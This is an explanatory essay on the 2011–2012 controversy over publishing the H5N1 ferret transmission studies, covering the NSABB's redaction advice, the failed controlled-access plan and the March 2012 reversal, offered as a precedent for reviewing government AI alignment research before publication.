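# The H5N1 ferret studies as a precedent for reviewing AI research before publication

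## The ferret studies and the idea of review before publication

The H5N1 ferret studies are two experiments on bird flu that set off an international argument over whether journals should publish the results. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. Each group altered a flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, and each sent a paper to a leading journal in 2011. That December, a US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), advised the journals to leave out key details. The board reversed its advice at the end of March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that spring and summer. The episode is one of the better-documented cases of a government asking outside experts whether a finished, unclassified result was too dangerous to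 publish. It is therefore a useful precedent for the newer question of who should decide whether a government-run AI safety research program publishes its results.

### Bird flu and the two experiments

H5N1, an influenza strain named for its varieties of two viral proteins, H and N, mainly infects birds. It began infecting people in China in 1997, when 18 people fell ill and six died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), a briefing for the US Congress. At the time of the ferret controversy, about 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections had died, as Tu noted in *Between Publishing and Perishing?* (2012). The share has since fallen to about 48%, based on the 997 cases and 478 deaths from 2003 to March 2026 listed in the World Health Organization's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for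 avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). The case count had reached 1,005 by early October, according to Herriman's *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (2026). Both death rates probably overstate the danger to a typical infected person, since people with mild infections seldom get tested.

The numbers have stayed small because the virus does not pass easily from one person to another. Nearly all the early patients caught it from poultry. The virus still seems to spread poorly between people. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) reports that when three dairy workers in Washington State fell ill in the autumn of 2026 and one died, investigators found no evidence of spread between people. The fear in 2011 was that the virus might become able to spread easily. The 1918 flu killed an estimated 50 million people with a much lower fatality rate than the one doctors were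 seeing in H5N1 patients. A virus that combined anything like H5N1's severity with ordinary flu's contagiousness could be worse.

Nobody knew whether such a virus was possible. Some scientists took H5N1's long failure to spread among people as a sign that it never would. Others thought it had not yet acquired the right combination of genetic changes. The answer mattered to governments because the likelihood of a pandemic affects whether vaccine development is worth funding. Expert panels had named the question a priority, and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) funded both groups to work on it. The groups used ferrets because ferrets with flu cough and sneeze and their airways resemble human ones in relevant respects, as Devitt (2012) explained in *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*, the University of Wisconsin's account of Kawaoka's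 work.

Both groups produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In Fouchier's study, *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets*, Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues (2012) found that a small number of genetic changes accompanied this ability in H5N1. None of the ferrets that caught the virus this way died, and a standard antiviral drug worked against it. Kawaoka's group used a hybrid, mostly the 2009 pandemic swine flu virus, with one protein from H5N1. In *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012), they reported that the hybrid also needed only a few changes to spread through the air. It caused weight loss and lung damage but killed no ferrets. They said they did not know whether the same changes would let a wholly avian H5N1 virus spread this way. Fouchier's result was more worrying because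 his virus was H5N1 throughout.

The first public accounts got the lethality wrong. *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), a CIDRAP News story from January, repeated earlier reports that Fouchier's virus had killed the ferrets in all cases. Five weeks later Fouchier and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, corrected this at a public meeting, which CIDRAP News covered in *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012). Ferrets died when researchers put very high doses of the virus deep into their lungs, but those that caught it from another animal's sneeze got sick and recovered. The virus also spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic strain. Fauci said that most of the experts at a World Health Organization meeting that February had arrived believing the earlier reports. So for some months people arguing about the Rotterdam laboratory's virus thought it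 was more dangerous than it was, and outsiders could not easily check because the data were in the disputed paper.

Even after the correction, no one knew how either virus would behave in people, and no one knows now, because no one can run that experiment. Experts also disagreed about what the findings were good for. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health officials could watch for the same changes in bird viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. Some of the changes had already turned up in nature. More than a dozen flu specialists told the journal *Nature* that they doubted this would work. According to CIDRAP News, they pointed out that laboratories around the world had submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database in the previous year, and that laboratories often sequenced samples months or years after collecting them. The specialists did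 value the work as basic science and as a warning. The risks were an accidental escape and the chance that somebody would use the papers as instructions. The Congressional Research Service noted that there is no accepted method for putting probabilities on any of this, so competent analysts could weigh the same facts and reach different conclusions.

### Dual-use research and ways of handling it

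Dual-use research is research done for a good purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. The ferret studies fit this description closely, since information that might help a health agency know what to look for might also help an attacker know what to make. The worry is older than biologists' adoption of the term. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) traces it to the mid-twentieth century, and to wartime nuclear research in particular.

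Dual-use research also occurs in AI. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A state alignment program is alignment research that a government runs or funds, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does on a modest scale. A result from such a program can be dual-use in two ways. First, a study of how a model's safeguards fail helps both developers who want to repair them and anyone who wants to get past them. Second, a result can lead to capability spillover, the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful or more marketable. For example, researchers developed the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Spillover has no close counterpart in the ferret studies, where the feared misuse was an attack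 and the more contagious virus had no commercial market.

In pre-publication review, someone other than the authors examines a finished result and decides whether, and in what form, to release it. The reviewer judges whether the result is safe to publish, whereas ordinary peer reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and interesting. A correct and interesting paper can still be unsafe to publish. The reviewer can restrict some details instead of withholding the whole paper. Redaction means publishing the paper without certain details, such as methods or data. Controlled access means giving those details only to vetted people. The two usually go together, because redaction alone would also keep the details from vaccine researchers and health agencies.

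Much depends on whether the reviewer's conclusion is advice or a binding decision. The NSABB only makes recommendations to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which can adopt them and pass them on to authors and journals but has no authority over what a journal prints. To bind anyone, a government needs a law or a contract. For basic research, the main legal tool in the United States is classification, the power to declare information secret and punish its disclosure. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, agencies are to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it where they must restrict it. Redaction with controlled access falls between unrestricted publication and classification, and Tu criticized it as an undefined category with neither the protections of secrecy law nor the benefits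 of openness.

In practice, the board's advice can be harder to refuse than the law suggests. Tu also pointed out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which houses the board, funds a great deal of biology, which leaves scientists and journals little leverage to refuse its recommendations. A case from 2005 offers some support for this. A journal published a paper by researchers without federal funding on how terrorists might poison the US milk supply, despite the health department's objections. One case proves little, but a researcher whose next grant depends on the NIH has more reason to follow the board's advice than one who doesn't need federal money.

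The timing of a review also matters. A funder that examines a proposal can change the experiment, attach conditions or decline to pay, but nobody yet knows the result. A reviewer who reads the finished paper knows what the danger is, but by then the knowledge exists and has often begun to spread. Fouchier had described his findings in general terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board reviewed either paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH had funded both groups but did not recognize that their results were dual-use until the papers went to the journals. By then the government could no longer change the experiments or decline to fund them.

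### From the anthrax letters to the NSABB

This happened despite an earlier warning. Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organizations. Officials soon said that the sender was most likely a microbiologist working in the United States. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this raised doubts about the security of dangerous germs and the trustworthiness of the scientists who handle them. The FBI eventually identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades studying anthrax in government laboratories. Tu used the case to question controlled access, because a scheme that admits qualified specialists with a legitimate need might well have admitted Ivins.

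Congress responded with criminal penalties for possessing dangerous agents without authorization. Such laws cover materials but not knowledge, which is harder to control. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee to consider that problem. Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the committee, which met between April 2002 and January 2003. The National Academies published its findings in 2004 as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, commonly called the Fink report.

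Fink's committee wanted most of the scrutiny to happen early, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have usually talked to colleagues and presented early results at meetings. The committee listed seven classes of "experiments of concern" that should be reviewed before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full. Two of the seven were experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible and those that change which species it can infect. The ferret studies, which came years later, belonged on that list. Local biosafety committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at hundreds of institutions, would screen proposals and send the difficult ones to a national committee at NIH.

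For finished papers, the committee recommended a lighter approach, in which scientists and journals would police themselves without formal government regulation. It rejected a "sensitive but unclassified" category for biology. It thought vague restrictions would drive good scientists out of research on defenses against biological weapons, and that this loss would outweigh the harm from an occasional dangerous paper, but it offered no measurements to support that judgment. It also proposed a board of scientists and security specialists that could guide the whole system and, on request, advise on particular manuscripts.

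The health department acted quickly on that last proposal. It chartered the NSABB in March 2004, according to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), another briefing for Congress. The charter allowed up to 25 voting members, none of them federal employees, with officials from the research agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community attending without a vote. Most of the board's twelve tasks concerned general policy, such as criteria for spotting dual-use research or a code of conduct for scientists, but one was to give guidance on specific experiments when they were novel or especially complex. At the first meeting, in June 2005, the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, told members that the government had created the board to provide guidance and leadership on research with potential for misuse, according to the board's minutes (NSABB, 2005). The early screening at the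 center of the Fink committee's plan developed much more slowly. When the ferret papers neared publication in 2011, the government still had no comprehensive system for it, and the board had to deal with finished manuscripts.

### The 1918 virus

The board had reviewed finished manuscripts once before. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic virus, which no longer circulated, to learn why it had been so deadly, and prepared papers for *Science* and *Nature*. Some critics thought it reckless to bring the virus back at all. The health secretary, Michael Leavitt, asked the NSABB to review the work before publication, and the members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They asked only for an accompanying editorial on the security implications, which *Science* printed.

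On the day the news became public, two senior officials, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), argued for openness in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. They also argued that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce, and that publication would draw more scientists into pandemic research and help them recognize dangerous changes in H5N1, which was then spreading through poultry in Asia. The first point is the strongest, but it also depends most on the particular case, because it hardly applies to a paper whose methods are new.

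Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, agreed with the outcome but resented the process. Fauci and Julie Gerberding, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had already looked at the paper and judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. The secretary's office then made what Kennedy called an "11th-hour intervention." Kennedy thought the board should write general principles and leave individual papers alone. He maintained that *Science* could and would have published whatever the board concluded, unless the government classified the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* ties this position to the 1985 directive.

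The review was too easy to be a good test. Several of the authors were federal employees, so the government could have known about the work long before it reached a journal, and it was in part judging its own research. The board was unanimous and gave the answer the editors wanted. In 2007, Shea asked whether a majority would be enough if members disagreed. He also noted that *Science* is American and *Nature* is British. If the board had advised against publication and *Science* had followed that advice, *Nature* could still have printed the companion paper with the genetic sequence.

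## The December 2011 advice to remove details

*Science* and *Nature* already had the two ferret papers when the board received them in October 2011. Accounts differ on who first raised concerns. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Fauci (2012) credited staff at his own institute, who saw that the results might be misused and sent the manuscripts to the NIH office that manages the board. A later review article, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, credits the journals' editors, who gave the papers special scrutiny and asked the board for an opinion. The board's members thanked the journals, their peer reviewers and the government.

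### The review and the votes

Paul Keim, a microbiologist at Northern Arizona University, was the board's acting chair. He and 21 other members later signed a public explanation of the advice. Sixteen of the 22 worked at universities, and the rest at places such as a biodefense institute, a medical technology company and a health foundation. According to the transcript of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Keim said that the board was outside the small community of influenza researchers and independent of the agencies that fund them. This gave members some distance from the authors, but it also meant that they needed flu specialists to help them interpret the papers.

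The government asked the board to assess how others might misuse the results, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating them, and recommend how to do so responsibly. Members consulted experts in influenza and public health (Keim, 2012, *The NSABB recommendations*). *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, 2012) describes two tools from 2007 that they also relied on. One was a definition of "dual-use research of concern," the board's name for the small share of dual-use research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The other was a guide to weighing the consequences of publishing or not publishing a result.

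The members voted in November. Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, reported a unanimous vote against publishing either paper in full and a split vote in favor of publishing redacted versions. He gave no count for the second vote and did not say what the dissenters wanted. Since nobody favored full publication, they presumably wanted to release less than a redacted paper, or nothing at all. In their public explanation, the members said only that they unanimously favored greatly limiting the details. Redaction therefore had weaker support on the board than outsiders could tell. Keim also told the senators that the schedule had been too tight for the work the review required.

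On December 20, 2011, NIH announced in a press statement that the health department had accepted the board's advice and passed it to the authors and editors as a nonbinding recommendation. Under the recommendation, the papers would report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work, its possible value to public health and the precautions they had taken. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them, and on a new policy for overseeing such research.

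### The board's reasons

The members explained their advice in *Science* on January 31, 2012. They feared that a person, an organization or a government would use the papers to develop a similar virus as a weapon, and they raised the possibility of a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. They judged the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a lesser worry was that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and have an accident.

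The board's members put no probability on an attack. They acknowledged that assessing the risk meant judging the intentions and abilities of possible attackers and how prepared the public was. Their case rested mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be. That is a reasonable way to think about a possible pandemic, but it makes it hard to decide which experiments to restrict, because almost any experiment that makes a dangerous pathogen more contagious has a terrible worst case. The members also believed that one of the new viruses spread efficiently between mammals and remained highly pathogenic, though Fouchier's later clarifications weakened that description.

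The members thought most of the benefit came from the basic finding that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread among mammals, because governments that knew this could prepare. They concluded that publishing this finding without the methods would give society the most benefit for the least risk. They recognized that this departed from the scientific custom of giving enough detail for others to repeat the work, and they called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

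This reasoning works better for some uses of the research than for others. A government can decide whether to pay for vaccines from the conclusion alone, but a laboratory looking for the same genetic changes in poultry samples has to know what they are. The board's argument therefore depended on getting the details to health laboratories some other way.

It was also unclear how much redaction would hinder an attacker. At a WHO meeting on the papers in February 2012, some participants pointed out that neither group had used new methods and that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. An unskilled person could do little even with the full text, because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, making such a virus would take knowledge and skill beyond what the papers contained. Redaction would matter most for people in between, who could follow a published method but could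 not have devised it. Nobody knew how many such people there were, or whether any of them wanted to cause a pandemic.

In November 2012 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity set out a more explicit test, listing four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting a paper: the work would produce a strain capable of substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and drugs would be inadequate, and misuse would require little additional information and no rare expertise. A paper did not necessarily need all four, and the board admitted that terms such as "near-term" required judgment. By this test, the case for redacting the ferret papers was strong on the lack of adequate vaccines and drugs but weaker on the ease of misuse.

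### What the law allowed

The US government had paid for both studies but had no ready way to stop either paper. The board's advice was not binding, and each paper involved either a laboratory or a journal abroad. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, Kawaoka had sent work done in Wisconsin to a British journal, while Fouchier had sent work done in Rotterdam to an American one.

That left classification, for reasons that go back to the Cold War. In 1982 a National Research Council panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University examined whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet Union. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the panel wanted most university research to stay completely open and some to be secret, with limited restrictions short of classification for a small "gray area" in between. National Security Decision Directive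 189, the 1985 policy on fundamental research (work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share), has no such middle category. It directs agencies to leave that research open or classify it.

The ferret papers fell in Corson's gray area. Tu thought that the directive ruled out the board's middle course of publishing the papers with details removed. That reading may be too strict, because the directive concerns controls that agencies impose, and authors and editors were free to refuse the board's request. The government evidently took the looser view. Its new policy on dual-use research, issued in March 2012, allowed agencies to request voluntary redaction, classify the research or withhold funding if they could not otherwise reduce a project's risks enough.

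Classification would have been a poor way to restrict these papers. At a workshop in May 2012, Lawrence Kerr of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence pointed to an executive order that forbids classifying basic research unless it is clearly related to national security. Research on a virus with pandemic potential might meet that standard. But classification would have kept the details from most of the foreign health officials and vaccine researchers whom the board wanted to reach, and it would have given the US government little control over a Dutch laboratory that already had the data.

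A funder can gain more power over publication by writing it into the contract before the work begins. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that his department's life-science contracts typically allow it to object to publication. But many universities dislike such terms, and some refuse federal money that comes with them. A funder that insisted on a veto might therefore have fewer good scientists to choose from.

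### How the authors and journals responded

Fouchier and Kawaoka initially accepted the recommendation, according to Tu, although both kept arguing in print that the research was needed. On January 20, 2012, they and several dozen other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that makes highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals and in work on the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies joined the pause. The board had discussed a different moratorium, on communicating such results widely until there was agreement on how to handle them.

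The editors of both journals voluntarily held the papers back. They agreed to consider redaction, but only if the government found a way to share the full details with the flu researchers and health agencies around the world that needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, and Philip Campbell, his counterpart at *Nature*, said they did not know how to give the information only to legitimate scientists.

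The two journals disagreed about withholding details. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication. The Congressional Research Service reported that by May 2012 *Nature*'s editors had decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting them to chosen recipients in any future case. *Science*'s editors still supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

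### Why nobody could set up controlled access

The government had no system for restricting such results. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a congressman that it had never needed one because the board had never before recommended withholding results. There was also little time to create one, since publication was due in March 2012, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

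The 22 participants at the WHO meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012, included people who knew the studies well and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. Controlled access worked at the meeting, but extending it to laboratories across the world was much harder. Participants asked who would qualify, which organization would decide, how it would deliver the details and whether recipients could keep them confidential. They concluded that nobody could build a workable system quickly enough and that redaction was not viable for these two papers.

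Deciding who would qualify was difficult because the people who had a use for the details were varied and widely scattered. Tu expected hundreds of scientists in the United States and abroad to need access. The list would also have to grow as new researchers entered the field. The Congressional Research Service added that someone would have to stop recipients from passing the details on, including in papers that built on the restricted work. Secrecy law would not have covered unclassified flu data, so the government would have had to find another penalty and enforce it in many countries.

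Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to forward the removed details and that "no agency was willing to take it on." An American agency would also have faced a political problem. Under an agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries share samples of potential pandemic flu viruses through WHO and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. A country that supplied samples might object if an American agency then decided which of its scientists could read the results, and it might stop sending viruses. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples under an older arrangement, so the new agreement did not strictly govern their work, but WHO warned ten days after the NIH announcement that the research must not undermine the agreement.

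Export law was another obstacle. The US Commerce Department controls technical information about certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, but exempts fundamental research. According to the Congressional Research Service, research loses that exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Researchers may then need a license to send the details abroad, or even to share them with a foreign colleague in an American laboratory, which the law treats as an export. It was less clear whether a voluntary redaction would have the same effect. The March 2012 policy warned only that restricting publication "may have implications" under export law. Health laboratories in other countries were among those who most needed the details, and withholding the details from the public might have made it illegal to send them to those laboratories without a license.

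Freedom-of-information law was another difficulty. In the United States, anyone can request records that a federal agency holds, and the law's national security exemption covers only classified material. An agency that kept the unredacted papers would have needed another legal reason to withhold them. The board said only that many of the open questions about controlled access were legal, so it is hard to judge how much freedom-of-information law mattered in 2012.

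When the board met again at the end of March, officials told members that they were still looking for a mechanism for controlled access. The health department eventually abandoned the idea for these two papers. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles, since the government already ran restricted databases and vetted scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. Controlled access has worked for a later paper, so the 2012 attempt mostly shows how hard it is to improvise such a system across many countries in about three months.

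### Whether the review came too late

The main objection to the board's advice was that it came after the government had funded the work, the researchers had finished it, and Fouchier had presented it in Malta. Many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results, according to Tu. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted all such research to stop, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile."

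This argument against redaction goes too far. Fouchier's public remarks were alarming but general. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news." An outsider could not repeat the work from such remarks. Colleagues who knew more could have leaked it, but until they did, redaction would have kept the details from everyone else. Nobody could say how long that would last.

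The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the government's procedures, and Keim largely accepted it. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that if he could do it again, he would make sure review began long before a paper reached the board. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, hoped the board would rarely again get involved after authors had submitted their manuscripts. The board had proposed a system of earlier oversight in June 2007. More than four years later, it was still waiting for an official response, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

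Someone reviewing the work earlier would have had plenty of information about its purpose. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, Roger Brent, a biologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, noted that flu researchers had said publicly since at least 2004 that they aimed to make a human-transmissible H5N1. NIAID had funded the two groups specifically to find changes that would make the virus more transmissible. Screening was also quick once the government required it in March 2012. Within a month, Fauci reported that NIAID had checked 381 outside grants and contracts and identified ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza.

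But screening research proposals would not have caught every dangerous result. In 2001, researchers in Australia working on pest control accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Nothing in their plans pointed to that outcome. When a result is unexpected, a funder has to rely on checks during the project or, failing that, on a review of the finished paper.

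## The March 2012 reversal

In late January 2012, *Science* and *Nature* were still holding the two ferret papers, and the authors had stopped doing experiments of that kind. About ten weeks later, the board withdrew its advice to redact the papers, although the experiments had not changed.

### The pause and the Geneva meeting

The flu researchers planned a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted about a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. When the 60 days ran out, they extended it so that US and Dutch officials could review how secure a laboratory doing this work should be, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). In April, Fauci and Inglesby told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the pause should continue. Fauci wanted laboratories to understand the new US policy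 on dual-use research first. Inglesby also wanted more confidence that the work would bring practical benefits. The researchers lifted the pause in January 2013.

The pause left open what to do with the two finished papers, and WHO took up that question at its February meeting in Geneva. It asked participants for practical answers about access to the findings and handling of the new viruses, and told them to leave the wider debate for later. Fouchier, Kawaoka, Fauci, Keim and editors from both journals took part, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Most participants were academic flu researchers.

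In its consensus statement, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted, the group said that publishing both papers in full was preferable "from a public health perspective." Participants thought the findings would help laboratories spot dangerous changes in bird viruses and might help with vaccines. Before publication, they wanted an effort to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions the studies raised. They also recommended extending the pause and leaving the viruses in the two laboratories. They set no deadlines. In *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University, saw a contradiction between the group's claim that the public health need was urgent and its agreement to an open-ended delay.

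The agreement was also less complete than some accounts suggest. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 22 scientists and officials signed a letter calling for full publication. But Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, told reporters when the meeting ended that Keim and Fauci had not supported that recommendation. Both still backed the board's December advice.

The choice of participants probably affected the result. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the group leaned against restrictions because it included so many scientists and because WHO wanted to protect its new agreement on sharing flu viruses. He thought society should decide how much safety is enough, because that is a question of values and the experts had a stake in the answer. Even so, the meeting put pressure on Washington. Fidler noted that most of the experts in Geneva had rejected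 the US government's position.

### The request to look again

On February 29, Fauci announced at a public meeting of the American Society for Microbiology in Washington that the government would ask the board to reconsider, according to Waters in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. Fauci said that he and others in the Geneva group had recommended that the authors revise their manuscripts and resubmit them to the board.

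At this meeting, Fouchier also corrected the reports about his virus's lethality. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, reported that the data Fouchier showed came from very few animals. The virus had spread to five of six ferrets in neighboring cages. Fouchier now said that it did not spread as well as seasonal flu, although a conference newspaper in Malta had quoted him the previous September as saying that it did. He did not respond when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy.

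Fauci told *Science* that the revisions had much less to do with new data than with making sure people understood the old data. Cohen reported that *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all seven said the clarification had not, at first, changed their views. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, said the problem was still that a laboratory had made a virus that could spread between mammals. The virus could also swap genes with other flu viruses, and nobody knew what would result.

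### The meeting of March 29 and 30

The board met in private on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a feature from *Nature*, gives the fullest account. With about 60 officials and administrators looking on, the voting members spent two hours silently reading the revised manuscripts, then heard from the authors and questioned Fouchier for about two more hours. A third researcher, who worked with both groups, explained how health laboratories could use the findings. Members also heard a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center.

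Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up controlled access quickly. That effectively ruled out redaction, which had been an option in November, so the members could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all.

On March 30 the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend that Fouchier release his data, methods and conclusions after making some scientific clarifications. The six dissenters thought he should release none of these. The members also said that Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals. No member had supported full publication of either paper in November, so all twelve in the majority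 had apparently changed their position.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority's main reason was that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that someone could soon misuse. These members now understood the results to mean that neither research group had made a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets.

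The majority also saw more benefit in publishing than before. Unpublished findings about how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature suggested that knowing the specific genetic changes could improve surveillance and help governments plan vaccines. Outsiders could not check this at the time. Yong (2012) reports in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant* that Fouchier told reporters some of the new information would appear in his own paper and some in another.

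The majority also feared that redaction would hurt international cooperation, because other countries would see it as the United States withholding information they needed for public health. They noted that both laboratories had followed strict safety rules and that the new US policy would catch risky research earlier.

The board's earlier explanation had stressed how bad the worst outcome could be, but the majority now asked mainly how soon and how directly someone could misuse the papers. Their general rule still allowed them to restrict a result if its risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. They evidently thought that the risks of Fouchier's paper, as they now read it, were not that great.

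The dissenters concluded from the same data that Fouchier's virus seemed as pathogenic as the wild strain he had started from. They thought his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. Inglesby, who was not on the board, made a similar case to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He argued that both viruses killed ferrets when researchers put them directly into the animals' airways, so he saw no evidence that the new virus would be milder in people. The ferrets that caught it through the air survived, which was reassuring, but there were only a handful of them. Keim acknowledged to the senators that some of the data were not definitive because there were so few animals.

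The dissenters also doubted that publication would help much in the near term. Wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and focusing too much on the mutations found in the laboratory could distract health agencies from more important ones. Existing surveillance was too slow to catch a contagious virus before it spread. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

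Both sides wanted better rules for future cases. The board asked the government for guidance on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, because it expected more such work on flu. It also urged the government to quickly develop a system for controlled access.

### Osterholm's letter and the replies

Michael Osterholm, who directed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. On April 12 he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and sent copies to the other members. Someone leaked the letter, and *Science*'s news site published it the next day. He argued that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred," according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012)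 in CIDRAP News, which his own center publishes. He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought the meeting was more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about carefully weighing risks and benefits.

His specific complaints were about missing evidence. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments were doing the same kind of research. Nobody who did frontline H5N1 surveillance spoke, although specialists at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the findings would change little without major new resources. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard. It left out irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories and extremists who might attack livestock. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu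 Publications* reports that he had also recommended several disinterested scientists whom NIH did not invite.

Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the board about a follow-up result that went beyond his manuscript. He expected the same dispute when Fouchier wrote that result up, and said the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript." The board's condition about leaving out additional information may refer to the same result, though Osterholm declined to say so when CIDRAP News raised the possibility (*NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, 2012).

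Two other dissenters shared some of his concerns. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, said the letter made "very valid points." David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that the process had felt unbalanced and that he had too little time to assess some of the new data, which had not yet gone through peer review.

NIH posted the board's detailed findings on April 14, two days after the date on Osterholm's letter. Several members said they had not known the document was coming out and had no chance to approve its final wording, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. This lends some support to the complaint that NIH managed the process too tightly, but nobody disputed the votes.

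On April 20, Collins announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice on both papers. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, gave much the same reasons as the board's majority. He said the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness and did not appear to enable direct misuse, and that he and Sebelius had also considered US law and international obligations.

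Patterson's reply to Osterholm is dated April 25, after the government had made its decision. She denied that NIH had designed the agenda to produce any outcome other than a rigorous discussion, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Her staff had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and could find no comments from Osterholm. She said NIH had received no suggestions from him about whom to invite, which contradicts his account. She also wrote that an official from the US Department of Agriculture and one from WHO had represented surveillance and control work, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

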